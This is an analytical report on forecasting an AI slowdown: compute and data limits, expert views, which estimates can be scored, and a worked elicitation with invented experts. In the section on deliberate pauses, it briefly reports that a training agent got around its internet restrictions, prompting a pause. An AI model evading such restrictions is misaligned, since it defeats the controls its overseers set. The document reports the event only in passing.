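Epoch AI thought in 2025 that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI reports that AI's power use is split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers, so moving everything to training would give a one-time increase of about threefold in training compute. If a company's total compute grows 2.2-fold a year and its training compute grows fivefold, training would take up all of its compute after about 16 months.

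OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers hold most of it, their computing power can grow only about as fast as total production. If their share is a quarter, and their computing power grows 3.5-fold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, they would hold all of it in about four years. Their growth would then slow to 2.5-fold a year, which is 73% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale.

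Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money, because better methods appear in the meantime. It expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up the difference, compute growth would fall to about two thirds of its earlier rate.

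Once no more chips can be moved to training, the growth of training compute would fall from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold, which is 49% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. The limits on companies' share of the world's chips and on the length of training runs are milder, but they could deepen the slowdown. The growth of one input has already slowed by a similar amount. Epoch AI reports that the AI computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is 51% of the earlier rate on the same scale, and AI capabilities improved faster during the same period. The comparison depends heavily on the 2023 baseline, because companies rushed to buy chips that year after ChatGPT's release. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant.

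### When public text runs out

Language models learn mainly from human-written text, and supply grows much more slowly than demand. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. In 2024 they revised the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

The forecast date moved because the new version counts more of the existing text as usable. The 2022 version counted mostly curated collections. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages could work at least as well, and that a model can learn from the same text several times before the benefit fades. The new version puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Experts on optical lithography made a similar mistake when they treated the lenses of the 1970s as fixed.

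The forecast also depends on how much developers overtrain their models. Overtraining means giving a model more text than is best for its size, which produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The newsletter *AI Forecasting* summarises the dates as about 2028 with no overtraining, 2027 if developers use five times the usual amount of text, and possibly 2025 if they use a hundred times.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast when the largest training set will be as big as the stock of public text. Their forecast covers only one input, so that date need not be when AI stops improving. *AI in 2030* accepts that human text may run out by 2030 but predicts that developers will get by with images, video and AI-generated text. Reasoning models already learn partly from their own attempts at problems, so developers can use computing power to produce training data. The shortage could therefore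 matter more for writing or judgement than for mathematics, where software can check the attempts. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the 2022 forecast came true, because leading developers do not publish what they train on.

### From slower inputs to slower AI

The model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker turns a forecast for computing power into one for METR's time horizon. Because it assumes that computing power limits the experiments behind better algorithms, in the long run

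growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total, the horizon's growth is a constant multiple of the growth in total computing power. Nobody has to estimate λ or β, because the past ratio already contains them:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

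Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. They then applied OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, and assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–30 rate afterwards and that computing power would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. Under these assumptions, the first system to complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than it would if the trend had continued. At 50% reliability, the delay is four years.

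The delay is longer at 80% reliability because systems reach a given task length later at that level, when more of the slowdown has taken effect. Suppose the doubling time rises from seven months to 21 at the start of 2028. Each doubling from then on takes an extra 14 months, so a milestone three doublings away at that point arrives three and a half years late, and one six doublings away arrives seven years late.

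The model deliberately excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress speeds up without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. They also show that adding human researchers to the model changes little if their number grows at about the same rate as computing power. A bigger problem is that the derivation starts from steady growth in the time horizon, and that growth has since sped up. Either computing power for research also grew faster, or something outside the model sped up.

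How much this assumption matters depends on the size of the slowdown. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) combines three trends. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold, for a combined growth of about 11-fold a year. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the combined growth would be about 4.5-fold a year.

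| If spending stops growing | Yearly growth | Share of the earlier growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving as before | 4.5-fold | 62% |
| Algorithms slow in step with computing power | About 2.1-fold | 31% |

If spending stopped growing, it would therefore cause a slowdown in Whitfill's model, but not if algorithms improve regardless. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than before. These figures imply roughly the same slowdown in the growth of computing power once spending levels off (1 / 0.31 = 3.2).

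The technologist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This is a reason to think that AI will not make up for a slowdown in scaling by improving itself. In a simple model of this feedback, each improvement leads to another one r times as large, and the process sustains itself when r reaches 1. Below that, the total gain is 1/(1 − r) times the original. Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so the feedback adds 11 to 25%.

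Naam also argues that returns are diminishing, so developers need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up the present pace. He still expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, and acknowledges that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, mostly due to AI assistance, suggests that AI speeds up its own development more than Naam thinks, though the lowest version of that estimate would fit his view.

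### What experts expect

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He argues that larger pretraining runs no longer bring the gains they once did, and that much of the recent improvement comes from letting models compute longer on each task. Developers pay for this additional computation every time somebody uses the model, rather than once, as with a training run.

One objection to Ord's argument is that developers can train the next model on the best results of those long computations, so that it produces similar results in less time. Another is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. But Ord's argument concerns the cost of going beyond what earlier models could do, which can rise even while the cost of matching them falls.

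Yoshua Bengio considers a stall possible but unlikely. He worries about a difficulty that nobody has foreseen, which no model of inputs would include. According to Landymore, he also told the Guardian that many of those investing trillions in AI expect advances to continue at the current pace, so a stall could cause a financial crash. The crash would cut spending on chips, which could turn a temporary technical problem into a longer slowdown.

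Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel to assess the field every five years. The panel's November 2026 report made headlines for claiming that scaling was reaching its limits. According to Constantin, the panel expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Constantin also quotes the panel's judgment that "AI is not yet paying its way".

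The panel's own summary is milder than the headline. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the panel's 12 conclusions, including two about AI progress that do not predict a stall. One is that limits on data and computing power are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and towards computation while a model is in use. These limits apply to one way of scaling, and the approach replacing it also uses computing power. The other is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

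Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, write that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that the current approach may "equally" reach its limits by then. They give no probability and do not define the limits, so this should not be recorded as a 50% forecast. The OECD has published four scenarios to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats slower, steady and faster progress as plausible. A government can test its plans against such scenarios, but no outcome would show that the scenarios were wrong.

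### Which estimates can be scored

| Estimate by | Quantity | Date | Probability | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is feasible | By 2030 | "Likely" | Only if someone attempts it and publishes its size |
| Epoch AI | One company has a trillion dollars of computing power | About 2035, not 2030 | None | Roughly, from company accounts |
| Epoch AI | Training runs reach nine months | About 2027 | 90% for 2025–2029 | Only if developers publish the length |
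| Villalobos and colleagues | Largest training set equals the stock of public text | 2026–2032 | 80% for the range | Only if developers publish the size |
| Whitfill and colleagues | One-month time horizon at 80% reliability | Seven years later than on trend | None | Yes, if tests can measure it and spending follows the projection |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Training compute grows three to four times more slowly | After 2027–2029 | None | Only if developers publish training compute |
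| Ord | AI progress slows appreciably | From 2027 | None | No, because he gives no growth rate |
| Bengio | Advances stall | None | "Unlikely" | No |
| AI100 panel | Scaling meets data and computing limits | Already happening | None | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Current approach reaches its limits | By 2030 | None | No |
| OECD | Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | By 2030 | None | No |

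The table gives numerical probabilities only for ranges of two inputs, the length of training runs and the supply of text, and none for AI progress slowing by a stated amount. LEAP's experts gave the slow scenario a 28% probability, but this is not an estimate of the chance of a slowdown, because that scenario includes a good deal of progress. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked AI experts for the probability that a trend in computing power would continue, but that trend has already ended.

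The estimates also disagree less than their wording suggests. Epoch's forecast that computing power can keep growing to 2030 is compatible with its forecast of longer lead times, because the first is about what is possible and the second is about what investors will do. The dates from 2027 to 2032 are partly based on the same few facts about chips, money and text, so an organiser should not count them as independent warnings.

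### Deliberate pauses and unpublished figures

In 2026 developers also began to slow their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, with no end date. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

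Short pauses have little effect on a yearly growth rate. If progress stops completely for two weeks and then resumes at the old pace, the year's growth rate falls by about 4%. It would take a six-month pause to halve it. Both figures assume that developers make up none of the lost progress, but they could make up some by using the chips that arrived during the pause.

A longer pause could look the same as a technical limit on METR's chart. It could also leave some forecasts untested. If governments stopped large training runs in 2028, no one would find out whether shortages of text or power would have caused a slowdown in 2030. Chip purchases might help distinguish a pause from a technical limit, since companies that expect to resume training will probably keep buying chips, while companies that have lost faith in scaling will not.

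Training compute would be the most direct evidence, but developers haven't published it for the closed models of 2026. As of July 2026, the largest training run of known size was still Grok 4's, from a year earlier. A forecasting question based on published figures would therefore have shown zero growth, and so a stall, even if developers had trained much larger models without disclosing the compute.

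It is also possible that nobody had trained a much larger model. Transformer, a publication about AI, explains that a pretraining run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would occupy about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months, when OpenAI had around 500,000 chips and needed many for customers and experiments. Chip sales and data centre sizes give an upper limit on training compute, but they don't show how much was used to train any one model.

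## An elicitation of AI slowdown, worked through with numbers

None of the published estimates gives a probability that AI progress will slow by a stated amount, so a lender or ministry that needs one has to ask experts for it. The example below combines the best-supported methods into one procedure. Its index scores are real, but the experts and their answers are invented.

| Step | What supports it |
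|---|---|
| Define a slowdown by a measured growth rate | Surveys in which wording moved dates by decades |
| Name a second measure in advance | Judgement |
| Calculate an extrapolation for comparison | Hindcasts on 53 technologies |
| Ask for a three-year probability, then for yearly chances by cause | Judgement; experiments show that splitting changes answers, not that it improves them |
| Ask seed questions | Tests on 49 panels, which predicted other seed questions |
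| Take private estimates before and after discussion | One experiment in which the second estimates were better |
| Average the probabilities | Mathematics, and results on seed questions |
| Score the forecast every year | Mathematics |

### The question and what could go wrong with it

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning at 6 points. Half of 14 is 7, so the organisers ask:

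> Will the highest score of any publicly released model rise by less than 7 points between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027?

They ask the same question about 2028 and 2029, each time assuming that no earlier year has met the condition. The threshold stays at 7 even if growth speeds up. Deliberate pauses count toward the condition, but the experts give a separate figure for them.

**Noise.** Organisers should test a rule on past data before they use it. This rule would never have triggered between September 2024 and September 2026, because the record rose by 11.5 to 18.4 points in every twelve-month period. It would have triggered in the year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, when the record rose by 0.3 points. The record then rose by 16 points over the following twelve months, so one slow year may not be the start of a long slowdown.

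An unusually good model at the start of the year can also make growth look slow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) report a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while Epoch's September trend line reaches about 170 by the end of 2026. If the record score were back on that line a year later, at about 184, it would have risen only about 10 points even though the trend had not changed.

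**Re-estimated scores.** Old scores shift as Epoch adds data. ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but Epoch's September table listed 162.5. Subtracting an old starting score from a new final one could therefore add 1.5 points of growth that never happened. The organisers take both scores from a single edition of the index, published three months after the year ends so that Epoch has time to test late releases. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market, also uses the latest official scores, but the person who resolves it may adjust the scores if their meaning changes, so forecasters have to guess what that person will do.

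*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new way of calculating the index. According to Epoch AI, a model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an index score. A model that saturated most benchmarks, scoring close to 100% on almost all of them, might therefore have no index score, and the record would appear to stand still.

Epoch also replaces perfect scores with 99.9%, because its formula can't produce 100%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, that corresponds to a capability of

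145.4 + ln(0.999 / 0.001) / 0.21 = 178

If Epoch used 99% instead, the result would be 167. A model's other benchmarks reduce the effect of this difference, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice still affects the index. The organisers therefore switch to their second measure if the leading model has fewer than six scores between 10% and 90%, a threshold based on judgement.

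Halving a growth rate makes sense only if a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that in theory it does. *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores, as they do for IQ. The index also combines fields that may improve at different rates. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the OpenAI model 166 overall, 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering.

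A company that delays a release for safety reasons could hold down the public record while its own research continues. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to 1.9 times. The main question covers only released models because outsiders can test them. The organisers ask separately for the chance that some company has an unreleased model at least 7 points above the public record, though that question may never resolve.

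The second measure is METR's 80% time horizon, which can replace the index if the index fails. At half its recent growth rate, the horizon would grow less than 2.8-fold in twelve months. METR may also run out of hard tasks. Tests of real work leave more room for improvement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met its standard for an employee. But such tests don't yet have a record long enough to show what half the earlier rate would be.

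The organisers use the second measure only if the first fails. If a slow year on either measure counted, and each measure independently had a 9% chance of a slow year, the combined chance would be 17%.

### An alarm for a change in the trend

A twelve-month rule is easy to score but slow. If growth fell to exactly half its old rate, noise would decide whether the rule triggered, and it would miss the change about half the time. Statisticians have developed change-point tests to notice such changes sooner. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The organisers would keep a running total of shortfalls:

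new total = old total + 2.6 − this quarter's gain (or zero, if the result is negative)

The 2.6 is about halfway between the usual quarterly gain of 3.5 points and half that gain. Normally the total stays near zero. Starting from zero, three quarters with gains of 1, 2 and 1 points would raise it to 1.6, then 2.2, then 3.8. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a level the organisers have chosen.

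| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 points | 3 years | 8 months |
| 3.5 points | 10 years | 13 months |
| 5.25 points | 30 years | 19 months |
| 7 points | 85 years | 25 months |

These approximate figures assume that quarterly gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, which is close to the scatter in Epoch's table. Anyone who wants to notice a slowdown within eight months must accept a false alarm about every three years. Waiting for stronger evidence makes false alarms rare, but a lender who waits may finance two more years of data centres in the meantime.

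The 3.5-point level seems a sensible compromise if an alarm only means that the panel forecasts again and doesn't resolve the question. Sarma and colleagues also recommend that decision-makers set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans.

A search through past data can use more information, but it still needs enough data on both sides of the change. Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models for the one measure where it found no acceleration, so it had little power to detect a break.

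### Yearly chances by cause

Iris, one of the invented experts, first directly estimates a 25% chance of a slowdown within three years. The organisers then ask her how likely each of four causes is to produce a slowdown in a given year, if no slowdown has happened before then.

| Cause | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in chips, power or spending | 4% |
| Falling returns from those inputs | 5% |
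| Shortage of training data | 3% |
| Deliberate pauses | 6% |

Engineers call this a fault tree. They split a failure into causes, estimate the probability of each and combine the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, and note that the method assumes engineers can list the causes in advance.

If the causes are independent, the trend survives a year only if it escapes all four:

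0.96 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.94 = 0.8316

The chance of a slowdown is then 16.8% a year, or 1 − 0.8316³ = 42.5% over three years. Iris's direct answer of 25% over three years works out to only 9.1% a year.

Assuming that the causes are independent probably makes the total too high. If the other causes occurred only in years with a deliberate pause, the yearly chance would be 6%, the chance of a pause alone. If no two causes ever occurred in the same year, it would be 18%, the sum of all four. Over three years these limits become 17% and 45%, so the figure that assumes independence is near the top of the range. If a data shortage always shows up as falling returns, its 3% is already included in the 5% for falling returns, and the total drops to 14.3% a year, or 37% over three years.

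Outcomes in different years can also depend on each other. If Iris thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 5% or 28.6%, the average is still 16.8%, but the three-year chance is 39%. A first year without a slowdown would make the lower rate more likely, so she should reduce her forecast for the second year to about 15%.

The organisers also calculate a baseline. Farmer and Lafond's random walk, applied to the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's table, gives about a 9% chance of a slow year and a 20% chance of at least one slow year in three. If the scatter in the data is only noise around a steady trend, the yearly chance is closer to 0.1%. Neither calculation allows for a break in the trend, so Iris may reasonably give a higher probability.

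They then show her both totals and ask her to find the cause of the gap. They ask whether each event would hold growth below 7 points for a whole year, whether she has counted anything twice, and whether her direct answer left out a cause she remembered later. Iris realises that a pause would have to last about six months, and cuts its chance from 6% to 4%. She counts most data shortages under falling returns, which leaves 1% for data. She also lowers inputs to 3% and falling returns to 4%, because existing data centres would keep progress going for a while. The new figures combine to 11.5% a year, or 31% over three years, which she accepts as her estimate.

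The organisers shouldn't simply average the two estimates, 25% and 42.5%. The result, about 34%, would be close to Iris's final estimate, but averaging wouldn't have revealed that she had counted data shortages twice or included pauses that were too short.

### Does splitting an event inflate its probability?

Experiments show that it often does. In a study the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, students put the chance that a random American's death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, splitting the category raised the total from 32% to 53%.

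Tversky and Koehler argue that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. The added evidence can correct an omission. Natural causes account for about 92% of deaths, so the higher total produced by splitting them was more accurate. But unnatural causes account for only about 8%, and splitting them raised an estimate that was already too high. A gap between the two totals therefore doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

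Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related bias in 2005. People seem to start by dividing probability equally among whatever categories they see, and then don't adjust enough. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias in their experiments, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

A small bias of this kind could explain Iris's whole gap. Suppose she believes that the chance of a slowdown is 9% a year, or 2.25% for each of four causes, and that every answer she gives moves 5% of the way towards an even chance. Asked once, she would say 11%. Asked about each cause, she would say 4.6% four times, and these answers would combine to 17%. (Fox and Clemen tested lists of categories, so applying their result to separate yes-or-no questions is an inference.)

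Slowdowns are uncommon in most years, so they are probably more like unnatural deaths than natural ones, which is a reason to be more suspicious of the higher total. Organisers can measure the effect by randomly assigning half the panel to give the direct answer first and half to start with the causes. If the second group's direct answers are much higher than those of the first group, which answered before seeing the list of causes, the list has probably influenced the second group.

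### From one expert to a panel

Each expert answers ten seed questions about AI and older technologies. The panel then follows the IDEA protocol, in which each expert makes a private estimate, joins a group discussion, and makes a second private estimate. In the discussion, Jack might point out that Claude Fable 5.2's high score makes 2027 more likely to look slow, and Kate might learn that a data centre she thought was cancelled is only delayed.

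| Chance of a slowdown by the end of 2029 | Direct | From causes | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 25% | 42.5% | 31% | 28% |
| Jack | 10% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Kate | 40% | 55% | 50% | 42% |
| Leo | 15% | 33% | 25% | 22% |
| Mia | 20% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| **Average** | 22% | 34% | 28% | 26% |

With equal weights, the panel's forecast is 26%. If Cooke's method gave Jack half the weight, Iris 30% and Leo 20%, the forecast would be 20%. The organisers should publish both, along with the individual answers. A lender who starts to prepare when the forecast reaches 20% would prepare in either case, but one who waits for 25% would need to decide how far to trust weights based on ten seed questions.

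If each expert's yearly chance of a slowdown is constant, the panel gives a 9.7% chance of one in 2027, 9.5% in 2028 and 9.4% in 2029, in each case assuming none has happened earlier. The chance falls slightly because each year of continued growth is evidence for the experts who thought a slowdown less likely.

### Scores while the trend continues

The organisers can score the yearly forecasts one at a time and stop after the first slowdown, so they don't have to wait until 2029 for a score.

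| | Chance for 2027 | Brier score if growth continues | Brier score if it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 4.9% | 0.002 | 0.90 |
| Panel | 9.7% | 0.009 | 0.82 |
| Kate | 16.6% | 0.028 | 0.70 |

If Kate doesn't revise her forecast, her yearly logarithmic penalties add up to the penalty for the original forecast. If growth continues for three years, she receives about 0.18 each year, or 0.545 in total, which equals −ln(0.58), the penalty for having given a slowdown a 42% chance at the start. If she does revise, the organisers can keep scoring the original forecast separately to see whether her revisions helped.

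Three years of continued growth would favour Jack over Kate by only about 1.5 to one. At that pace, growth would have to continue for 18 years to favour him by ten to one. A slowdown in 2027 would favour Kate by 3.4 to one, which isn't decisive either.

Checking the index more often hardly helps. Twelve-month periods ending in each month from December 2027 to December 2029 would produce 25 results, but neighbouring periods share eleven months, and all 25 cover only three separate years. The organisers could also score questions about the causes, such as whether spending growth halves or a leading developer stops training for six months. Four such questions a year would give twelve outcomes in three years. If the correlation between each pair of outcomes were 0.5, the twelve would provide about as much information as 1.8 independent outcomes.

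Running the same procedure on other technologies would produce outcomes faster. A panel that forecast twenty trends, from batteries to gene sequencing, would have up to sixty yearly forecasts to score by the end of 2029, and some of the trends would probably have slowed by then.
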